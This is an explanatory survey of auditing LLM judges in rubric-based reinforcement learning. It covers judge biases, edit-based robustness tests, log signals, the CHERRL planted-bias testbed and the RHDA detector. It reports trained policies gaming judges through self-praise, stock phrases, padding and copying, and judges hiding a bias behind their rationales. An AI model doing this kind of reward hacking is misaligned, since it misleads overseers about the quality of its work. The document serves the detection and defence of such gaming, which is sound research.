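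The researchers tried three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each of those criteria, with quotations but no verdict. It could not change the notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them alone.

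These are the results for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 pairs:

| Way of judging | No labels: tie / summary 1 / summary 2 | With labels: tie / summary 1 / summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 |
| Criteria, evidence not fixed | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 |
| Evidence fixed before scoring | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 |

The other four judges, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. But it's unclear how much of the shift came from what the labels said. With the labels swapped, the direct-verdict judges still mostly chose summary 1. The paper describes this result in one place as following the labels and in another as resisting them. The mere presence of labels may have pushed the judges towards summary 1, so an auditor should test each cue in both directions.

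Fixing the evidence also reduced the effect of padding. When the researchers lengthened one summary without adding content, the direct-verdict judges moved 4 to 11 points towards it. Judges with criteria but no fixed evidence moved 9 to 14 points, and those with fixed evidence moved at most 2. A list of criteria alone evidently does not protect against a preference for length.

The main reason to doubt this remedy is that it returned a tie in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled comparisons. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always answered "tie" would have looked even more robust. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same after an irrelevant edit and change after a relevant one. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first condition scored only 0.319 on the second. Tests with irrelevant cues can't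 reveal this weakness, so an audit also needs edits that should change the verdict.

A rubric judge could apply the same remedy in two calls. The first call copies the passages that are relevant to each part of a criterion, and the second receives only the criterion and those passages. Padding and self-praise can't affect the second call unless the first one copies them. But the choice of passages could still be biased, and the second call would miss a contradiction in any part of the response that wasn't copied.

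### Deciding whether a shift is real

Some verdicts change even when the judge grades the same input again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran judges ten times on comparisons behind 15 expected rankings of models, and two of the rankings failed because a judge's verdicts differed between runs. An auditor should therefore also have the judge grade the unedited responses twice, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

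Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, give a statistical test for this. They start from a reward model's confidence that the better of two responses is better, measured before and after an edit. The test then has three steps:

1. Subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it, for every pair, and compute a test statistic from the average difference.
2. Randomly reverse the sign of each difference and compute the statistic again, many times over. If the edit has no effect, "before" and "after" are interchangeable, so the real result should look like one of these random ones.
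3. Count how often a random result is at least as large as the real one.

With *B* random results, of which *c* are at least as large as the real one:

**p = (c + 1) ÷ (B + 1)**

**effect size = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences**

A small *p* means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but in a large enough sample even a trivial shift produces a small *p*. Zang and colleagues reject a reward model only if *p* is below a chosen threshold and the effect size is above a chosen tolerance.

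The method needs a confidence value, which a rubric judge can supply through its probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With plain true/false verdicts, the test reduces to comparing the verdicts that changed with tosses of a fair coin. Suppose an auditor pads 200 responses and 12 verdicts change, 10 from "not met" to "met" and 2 the other way. A fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 12 tosses about 1.9% of the time, so *p* is 0.019. The verdict shift rate is 6%, the net shift is 4 percentage points, and the effect size is 0.17.

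That looks significant, but the auditor will usually test several edits. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Zang and colleagues limit false alarms with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In the standard procedure, the auditor sorts the *p* values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with a threshold of 0.05 × *k* ÷ the number of tests. The last *p* value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all those before it. Zang and colleagues' version relaxes the threshold for groups of edits that seem to contain more real effects.

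If padding were the only one of six edits with a low *p*, the standard procedure would require that *p* to be below 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.0083. The padding result would not meet that threshold, and the auditor should test more responses before drawing a conclusion.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten edits to the models' inputs. On ordinary chat, adding a random web link after the user's request significantly lowered confidence in the better response for 13 of them. They also used ten of the models to train two policies each, one in normal conditions and one with similar edits added. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse its second policy did against its first (a rank correlation of −0.88). Because they picked five models with low vulnerability and five with high, the correlation looks stronger than it would across all 26.

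### A test set for a rubric judge

The human-labelled sample is a good starting point, because the labels show whether a changed verdict became wrong or right. The auditor makes an edited copy of each item for each row of this table and has the judge grade it:

| Edit | Correct result | What another result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Put the criteria in a different order | no change | the verdict depends on a criterion's position or its neighbours |
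| Add length by restating points already made | no change | the judge rewards length |
| Add a sentence praising the response | no change | the judge accepts the response's claims about itself |
| Change headings, lists or bold type | no change, unless a criterion concerns formatting | the judge rewards appearance |
| Remove the passage that meets the criterion | "met" becomes "not met" | the verdict did not depend on that passage |
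| Replace the response with one that has no content | no positive criterion is met | the judge gives credit without evidence |

The order of the criteria can affect verdicts a lot, but only when the judge sees several criteria at once. In tests on medical conversations, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that shuffling up to ten criteria changed between 10% and 22% of verdicts, depending on the judge. All the verdicts on a response stayed the same in only 18% to 42% of cases. Chance explains little of this, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time on repeated gradings. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that scores changed less when the system first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and required evidence.

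When a judge scores a response higher for padding, its rationale may refer to the response's "detail" or "thoroughness". The auditor has to decide beforehand whether such words count as mentioning length. Counting them separately makes sense because they present the padding as a merit.

Some developers already guard against self-praise. The prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) tells the judge to use the actual answer "rather than claims of compliance" and to treat any instructions in the answer as content to evaluate. The test shows whether such a warning works. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that it would help but not eliminate the problem.

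Removing a passage tests whether the judge's verdict depends on its content. In the medical example, deleting the reason for seeing a doctor should change criterion B from "met" to "not met", even if the time limit remains. If the verdict stays at "met", the auditor should check whether another passage gives a reason. If none does, the judge was not relying on the reason, even if its rationale quoted it.

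A related test keeps the response and reverses the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran this test on 1,000 medical conversations with answers from two models. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of the other's. An unchanged verdict may still be correct, because a response that says nothing about doctors meets neither "recommends seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor". The safest reversal is a plain negation, such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor", because every response then meets exactly one of the two criteria.

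Some judges have given credit to answers without content, but the correct reward for such an answer isn't always zero. Under the rubric in the medical example, a perfect judge would give an empty response 4/14, or 0.286, because it avoids stating a false dose. The auditor should compare the judge's reward with this figure.

A program can reorder criteria and change formatting, but padding usually requires a language model, which may add new content by accident. Someone should read a sample of the edited responses to check that the edits haven't changed the correct verdict. The judge should grade each version three times, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment, and the unedited version another three times. For 200 items and the five edits other than reordering, this takes 4,200 calls, about 0.3% of the 1.36 million verdicts in the training run described earlier.

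The test needs repeating during training, on the policy's newer responses.

### Could judges learn to disclose their influences?

If a judge reliably wrote "I preferred this response partly for its length", the auditor could find the problem in the log without experiments. This is plausible, since Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B already mentioned some labels in about half or more of their rationales.

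Rewarding a judge for disclosing an influence requires knowing when that influence was present. The rationale can't supply that information, so the training would depend on the same experiments that disclosure was supposed to replace. It would also cover only the cues the developer had thought to test. A judge might learn to mention length in every rationale, which would earn the reward but give the auditor no useful information. Qwen3-235B's results show that a judge can mention a cue and still follow it. A developer who already has pairs of original and edited responses could instead address the error in the reward directly by training the judge to give both responses in a pair the same verdict.

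Training the judge's written reasoning could also make it less informative. If a developer penalises a judge for writing about length, the judge may learn to stop mentioning length while still preferring long responses.

An auditor can also look for bias in the judge's internal activity, without relying on what it writes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found patterns in the internal activity of seven judges that corresponded to seven scoring biases. Adding a pattern to a judge's activity produced biased scores on clean responses, and subtracting it restored normal scores on responses that had triggered the bias. The patterns also helped predict the judges' mistakes on three new benchmarks, much better than text-based methods did. An auditor could use them to monitor every verdict, but only with access to the judge's weights, and would still need edited responses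 to find the patterns.

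## Finding abnormal scores in training logs

The training log can reveal influences on the judge's scores that an auditor didn't think to test with edited responses. During training, the policy's responses drift towards whatever the judge overrates, and the drift shows up in the scores and the text.

### Six cheap signals

A program can compute these six signals from the log without calling another model. Each can have a harmless cause, so the last column lists what to check first.

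| Signal | What may be wrong | Innocent cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most scores are at or near the maximum | the judge can't tell good responses from bad ones | the prompts have become easy for the policy | have the judge grade deliberately flawed responses |
| All responses in a group get the same score | the judge overlooks real differences | the responses are equally good, or identical | read the responses side by side |
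| One criterion's pass rate jumps while the others stay flat or fall | the policy has found a cheap way to earn that credit | the criterion is easy to learn | label a sample of the newly credited verdicts |
| Longer responses score higher | the judge rewards length | longer responses contain more of what the rubric asks for | pad some responses and grade them again |
| A phrase spreads among top-scoring responses | the judge rewards the phrase | the prompts call for it | delete the phrase and grade again |
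| More judgments return no score | the responses have become hard to grade | server errors or a limit on the judge's output | compare failure rates for different kinds of response |

None of these signals has a natural threshold, so the auditor should compute each one on the starting policy's responses and look for changes from that baseline.

**Scores at the maximum.** In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plans for solving programming problems, and a second, fixed model turned those plans into code. In one version, part of the reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rated each plan against a rubric. Of 600 logged ratings, 573 were 1.0, the maximum, and the mean was 0.990. The second model solved about 52% of the test problems using the trained model's plans, so it's unlikely that nearly every plan was perfect.

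The reward formula multiplied the rating by a measure of how much the plan helped the second model. Multiplying by 1.0 changes nothing, so the judge had almost no effect on which plans the training reinforced. The resulting policy did slightly worse than one trained only on whether the code passed its tests (51.5% against 52.3%). Han and colleagues also used the same rubric to train a reward model to tell sound reasoning from subtly flawed versions. Replacing the judge with that model raised the result to 54.9%, which suggests that the problem was the judge, not the rubric.

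Scores can also bunch at the maximum because the judge doesn't see what went wrong. *Learning What to Change* (2026) studied tutoring agents, which write material for students and update the students' records. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent's written output earned full marks in 169 of 180 trials, but the records ended up in the required state in only 92. The text may have deserved its marks, but even a strict judge can't detect errors in the records if it reads only the text.

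**Ties within a group.** Some ties come from the policy rather than the judge. *Priced, not passed* (2026) describes an agent, based on Qwen3-8B, that looks for errors in accounts. A program, not a judge, calculates its reward from the money lost. After the agent learned to imitate a stronger model's examples, it stopped reporting any errors. Its four attempts at each task lost exactly the same amount of money, so the reward never varied within a group and the agent couldn't learn from it.

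**Pass rates per criterion.** A rising total can hide a decline in an important criterion. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a medical model only for its final answers raised its average score across five qualities from 3.42 to 3.65. Correctness, relevance and consistency improved, but factual support fell by 0.43 points.

A sudden rise in one component of the reward is also worth checking. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) added a reward for citing statutes that exist. During training this reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the law barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The reward was the fraction of citations that were real, which unintentionally let the model raise it by adding real citations without removing invented ones. For example, an answer with one real and one invented citation scores 0.5, and adding eight real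 citations raises that to 0.9.

**Length.** The auditor should measure the correlation between length and reward within groups, by subtracting the group's mean length and mean reward from each response's values. Otherwise, the result may only show that the policy does better on prompts that need long answers. Length can also increase during training without a biased judge. Han and colleagues' policy that learned only from test results, without a judge, wrote plans averaging 166 tokens, compared with 128 for the untrained model.

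**Repeated phrases.** A program can count how often each short phrase occurs in the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompts. A phrase that is equally common in both may just be the policy's style, or it may have already spread to every response, like "within 48 hours, without fail" in the medical example. Such a spread can be found only by comparing the responses with those from earlier training steps.

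**Missing scores** are easy to overlook because averages leave them out. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions using retrieved documents. The rewards were simple word-matching formulas meant to approximate the qualities judges score, and some of the models learned to copy the documents. Nagori then graded the answers with RAGAS Faithfulness, a judge-based measure of whether the documents support an answer. RAGAS returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions.

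Suppose the answers that get a score average 0.95. If 5% of scores are missing, the average over all answers is between 0.90 and 0.95. If 35% are missing, it is between 0.62 and 0.97. An auditor should report this range, or at least the share of missing scores, next to every average. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation tool, treats an unreadable verdict as an error, and some of its checks can return an explicit "unknown", so these cases can be counted.

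The copied answers were also often wrong. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the trained models averaged 21% accuracy, against 51% for the untrained model, when Nagori counted only answers that the models stated themselves. Accuracy did not fall when a model gave its answer before it started copying. A penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against gaming, made the copying worse. Models trained with it copied in 99% of cases, compared with 27% when Nagori only cleaned up the text. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) likewise found that common defences moved the problem elsewhere. After any fix, the auditor should recompute all six signals, including those that previously looked normal.

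### A testbed with planted biases

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so it's hard to say whether a warning came in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this with CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers plant the bias themselves. One judge grades each response against the rubric, which gives a clean score between 0 and 1. Another judge checks only whether the response contains a chosen feature. The reward is:

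**reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)**

The researchers tried four features:

- **words:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free"
- **tone:** a polite or reassuring closing
- **self-praise:** a statement that the response is good or meets the user's needs
- **format:** a rigid three-part structure

They planted each feature in two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (medical conversations), for a total of eight runs. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

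Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking, with the reward climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The two exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The researchers think the policy rarely wrote reward-hacking responses in those settings, so training had little to reinforce.

The hacking made the policy worse. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. A general benchmark could miss this kind of harm. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praise policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while the policy trained without a bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praise policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, perhaps because the grading model shares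 some of the planted preferences.

### Dating the onset

To date the start of hacking, the researchers combine two measurements at each training step:

**reward gap = average of (reward − clean score) over all responses**

**shortcut prevalence = high-scoring responses with the feature ÷ all high-scoring responses**

Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of the responses earned it. A response is "high-scoring" if its reward is at least 0.99. A program finds the feature by matching text patterns. The researchers leave out the prevalence for any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring responses.

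They smooth both measurements by averaging each step with the two before it and the two after it. The onset is the first step at which the gap and the prevalence both reach their thresholds. Any one choice would be arbitrary, so they try 12 combinations of thresholds and take the step that comes up most often, or the earliest of these if there is a tie. They also report the range from the earliest onset to the latest.

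Here are some invented checkpoints, already smoothed:

| Step | Reward gap | Shortcut prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 101 | 0.07 | 16% |
| 102 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 103 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 104 | 0.11 | 27% |
| 105 | 0.13 | 29% |
| 106 | 0.14 | 33% |

With thresholds of 0.08 and 15%, the onset is step 102. The prevalence is already high enough at step 101, but the gap is not. The 12 combinations give these dates:

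| Gap threshold | Prevalence 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 106 |
| 0.10 | 103 | 103 | 104 | 106 |
| 0.12 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 106 |

Steps 103, 105 and 106 each come up three times, so the onset is step 103, with a range of 102 to 106. The tie shows that the single date is partly a convention and that the range matters too. The smoothing uses two later steps, so anyone applying the rule during a live run will get each date at least two steps late.

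### Why some biases take hold sooner

The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478:

| Planted bias | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Words, HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Words, VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

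The odds ratio shows whether the feature tends to accompany good responses early in training:

**odds ratio = (good responses with the feature ÷ good responses without it) ÷ (poor responses with it ÷ poor responses without it)**

If 20 of 100 good responses and 10 of 100 poor ones contain a phrase, the ratio is (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the phrase is more common in good responses, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor ones. The researchers counted a response as good if its clean score was above 0.5 and used only the first 60 steps, before any hacking began.

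Within each set of tasks, the policy learned the biases with higher ratios sooner. GRPO makes whole responses more likely, so a phrase that often appears in good responses becomes more common too, and the policy earns the bonus more often. Self-praise mostly appeared in poor responses, whose low clean scores offset part of the bonus.

With only six runs, the ratio can't predict the step at which onset will occur. Format on VerInstruct and words on HealthBench had similar ratios (0.86 and 0.91), but their onsets were 210 steps apart. Using the first 30 steps instead of 60 raised the ratio for format to 1.01. The ratio is more useful for choosing which features to watch, provided the auditor has human labels or a reference panel to identify good responses. A high ratio may also mean that the feature actually improves responses.

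How often to check depends on how fast a bias spreads after its onset. In the HealthBench run with planted words, prevalence rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. An auditor who looked only every 100 steps could have missed the whole transition. The format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because the structure was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time.

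### An agent that reads the log

The onset rule needs the clean score and a description of the planted feature, and an ordinary audit has neither. The CHERRL researchers therefore built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model that searches for hacking in a more realistic log. It sees only the training step, the prompt, the response, the total reward and the rubric. It has four groups of tools:

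- **Inspect** reads responses from chosen steps.
- **Analyze** finds words that go with high scores and checks for known biases.
- **Compute** runs Python programs that the agent writes.
- **Reason** keeps track of hypotheses and issues the alert.

The search goes from coarse to fine. In one trace from the HealthBench run with planted words, the agent first sampled responses from early, middle and late steps. It noticed that later responses often ended with "feel free", so it measured the phrase's frequency at several steps to find where the rise began. It then looked closely at the steps around the rise and reported an onset at step 91, which matched the reference date.

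An alert has three fields. With invented percentages, one for this run might look like this:

```json
{
  "onset_step": 91,
  "evidence": [
    "step 20: 2% of top-scoring responses close with 'feel free'",
    "step 91: 21%",
    "step 110: 58%"
  ],
  "onset_basis": "The phrase is rare before step 91, then spreads quickly and keeps earning high scores."
}
```

The researchers compared two versions of RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on four models. They also tested two simpler monitors, which judged each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately. For each step, the researchers gave both monitors three responses with the policy's reasoning, and gave one monitor the rewards as well.

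| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Error outside the reference ranges (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 | 3 |
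| Step-by-step monitor with rewards | 300 (three runs) | 255 | 3 |

The best version of RHDA was off by an average of 20 steps per run, or 120 steps in total. Of those, 82 came from the format bias on VerInstruct, which developed so gradually that the agent's date still fell within the reference range. Claude Code with the same Qwen model was off by 198 steps in total, so RHDA's tools and instructions seem to account for part of its advantage. But with so few runs, one bad date can determine the ranking. For example, 302 of Haiku's 420 steps of error came from a single run.

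RHDA also cost only about five cents per run. Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the HealthBench run with self-praise, the version with Qwen3.5-397B gave a date only one step off but wrongly identified a formatting template as the cause. Before acting on an alert, an auditor should remove the suspected feature from some responses and have the judge grade them again.

### Comparing early responses with late ones

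The step-by-step monitors missed the problem in all three HealthBench runs. "Feel free to ask if you have more questions" is a normal way to end a medical answer, so a single response that ends that way gives a monitor no reason to flag it. The problem is visible only when comparing responses across training, because most high-scoring responses come to end that way and few did at the start. Showing the monitors the rewards didn't help, since a high reward for one polite answer isn't suspicious either.

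Comparing only the first and last steps isn't enough to date the onset of hacking. During development, a version of the agent based on Qwen3-235B compared only those steps in the VerInstruct run with planted words. It correctly recognized the hacking but dated its onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, instead of the reference onset at step 116. If a developer had gone back to a checkpoint from just before step 631, the policy would still have been hacking.

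A person can follow the same procedure by hand. In a 600-step run, the auditor might read 20 top-scoring responses from every 100th step and note any feature that becomes more common. A program then counts how often that feature appears at every tenth step, and the auditor reads more responses from around the point where the count starts to rise. CHERRL recommends including evidence in the report that the feature is rare before the onset, rises sharply during the transition, and continues to earn high rewards afterwards.

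### How far the results carry over

CHERRL's setup is much simpler than ordinary training. All the runs used the same small policy, and each had one planted bias with a fixed bonus worth half of full marks. The rewarded features also left obvious traces in the text. Real judges have several weaker biases that interact, and some of their effects are harder to detect. For example, if a policy learned to sound more certain than the evidence allows, there would be no single phrase to count.

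The clean judge also has biases. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095, about as large as the thresholds for the reward gap. This difference doesn't affect the gap in CHERRL, where the clean score cancels out and only the bonus remains, but it matters to an auditor measuring a gap in an ordinary run.

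That auditor would need a substitute for the clean score, such as a reference panel's grades on a sample of responses from each stage. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses a similar approach for mathematics and code, grading the same saved answers with different scorers to see how much of a model's improvement depends on the scorer. If the panel is stricter than the training judge, their scores will differ from the first step, so the warning sign is a gap that grows. A bias that the panel and the judge share would not produce a gap.

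We also don't know how often these detectors raise false alarms. The researchers tested them only on the six runs with hacking, where a detector that always raised an alarm would have missed none of them. RHDA's instructions allow it to finish without an alert if no hypothesis holds up, but the paper reports no results for the two runs in which the planted bias didn't take hold.

The early alerts are somewhat concerning. Claude Code with Opus reported hacking 180 steps before the reference onset in one run, and Haiku did so 302 steps before it in another. The step-by-step monitor was 146 steps early in a third. If those runs had ended before the planted bias took hold, the alerts would have been false alarms, at least about that bias.

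The next test is to run the detectors on the two runs without hacking and the two policies trained without any planted bias. Four runs without a false alarm would still be weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a detector that raises them on half of such runs would pass all four about 6% of the time. Until the false-alarm rate is better known, an auditor should treat an alert as a reason to label responses from before and after the suspected onset.

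## Telling a judge's error from a defect in the rubric

Labels from before and after an alert can confirm that training went wrong, but the auditor still has to find out why, because a better judge won't fix a defective rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, separate the two causes with two comparisons:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
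| Training judge against stronger judges | responses and rubric | the judge | judge error |
| Stronger judges with the rubric and without it | responses and judges | the rubric | rubric defect |

### The four training runs and the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts, all from a collection called RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

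Before training, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on responses to 1,000 prompts in each field:

| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
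| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The shares of unmet criteria that the weak judge credits must therefore be higher than the reported 10.3% and 19.8%.

The researchers combined the panel's verdicts in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

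- **Majority vote** (two of three) measures the accuracy of candidate judges. It's also one way to pick the preferred response in the second comparison.
- **Unanimous agreement** determines the reference reward, in which a criterion earns credit only if all three members credit it.
- **Unanimous rejection** identifies incorrect credit. The training judge's credit counts as incorrect only if all three members reject it.

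A criterion the panel disagrees on therefore earns nothing in the reference reward, but it doesn't count as incorrect credit either. So the gap between the training reward and the reference reward includes disputed cases as well as clear mistakes.

The panel isn't a perfect standard. The researchers tested its members and both judges against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The experts' labels support trusting the panel over GPT-4o-mini, but they don't show that it is better than GPT-OSS-120B. The answers the experts labelled came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy late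 in training.

### The exploitation rate

To measure judge error during training, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the credit the policy has just gained. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge credits it at one checkpoint but did not credit it at the one before, for the same prompt. Then:

**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria**

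Suppose the medical policy's latest response gains credit on three criteria:

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel members who credit it | Incorrect credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identifies the likely cause | 5 | 3 of 3 | no |
| B: gives a time limit for seeing a doctor and a reason | 3 | 0 of 3 | yes |
| C: asks about other medicines | 2 | 1 of 3 | no, because the panel is split |

The exploitation rate is 3 ÷ (5 + 3 + 2), or 30%. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, C would count too and the rate would be 50%, so auditors need to state which rule they used when they report the rate.

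With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's newly gained credit was undeserved.

The rise from 39% is a warning sign of hacking, but the starting level alone is not, because some verdicts change by chance between checkpoints. When a lenient judge starts crediting an unmet criterion by accident, that mistake counts as newly credited. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% under the weak judge and climbed by about 25 points, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

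Training with the weak judge helped at first. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

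Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so we can't tell how much these figures vary between runs. But Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with different policies. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics every 20 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult medical prompts, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. Almost all of the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini giving too much credit. On at most 3.1% of criteria, it withheld credit that Sonnet gave.

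If Sonnet were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would not have fallen while the training judge's rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's errors might still have changed with the policy, as they did for Liu and colleagues' reference judge.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also studied why the training judges gave credit that the whole panel rejected. For 53,447 such verdicts, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all four judges' explanations. It then wrote one sentence about the requirement that the training judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three types, shown here with invented examples:

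| Type of failure | Criterion | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | "explains three side effects" | names three side effects and explains one |
| Treating implied content as stated | "tells the patient not to drive" | says the medicine causes drowsiness |
| Checking imprecisely | "recommends a kidney function test" | recommends "routine blood tests" |

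The first type matches the partial-satisfaction errors in RuVerBench. The boundaries between types are not sharp, though. The second type also includes a recommendation that lacks a required explanation, so the mistake on criterion B, a time limit without a reason, could be of either the first or the second type.

The proportions of the three types stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the exploitation rate rose. The policy seems to have written more and more responses that triggered mistakes the judge was already making, rather than finding new kinds to exploit. An auditor can therefore look for these weaknesses before training by checking the judge's verdicts on the starting policy's responses. A monitor that flags only new kinds of error during training could miss the rise in exploitation.

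This result depends on broad categories, and a new trick could easily fall under "checking imprecisely". GPT-5.4 was also told to explain why the judge "was fooled", so it could not answer that the judge was right. It was a member of the panel too, so its explanations partly justified its own verdicts.

### Tracking progress without a panel

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy being trained, called the *self-internalization gap*. It takes three steps:

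1. Put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have the policy write a response.
2. Record the log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of that response, with the rubric still in the prompt.
3. Remove the rubric from the prompt and record the log-probabilities of the same tokens again.

**gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric**

For example, if the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.5, so each token is on average e^−0.5, or 61%, as likely without the rubric as with it. If the average without the rubric later rises to −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.2 and each token is on average 82% as likely. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the criteria, the kind of response it writes when it can see them.

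This works because a response written with the rubric in view is a good target. In the weak medical run, the panel gave those responses a reference reward of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 for the policy's ordinary responses. The target stayed good throughout training, so the gap didn't close merely because it got worse.

Within each of the four runs, the gap and the reference reward correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. With the strong judge, both rose steadily, so a high correlation is not surprising. The runs with the weak judge are better evidence, because the gap and the reference reward both peaked around the middle of training while the training judge's reward kept climbing. For three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, choosing the checkpoint where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing the one with the highest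 training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

Longer and more formulaic responses after training probably don't fully explain why the gap closes. Medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing with the weak judge.

The measure requires the policy's token probabilities, which a developer training the policy has. More seriously, it can't detect a rubric defect, because the target response is itself an attempt to satisfy the rubric. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing until near the end of training, even though the responses had become worse by another standard.

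### Grading with and without the rubric

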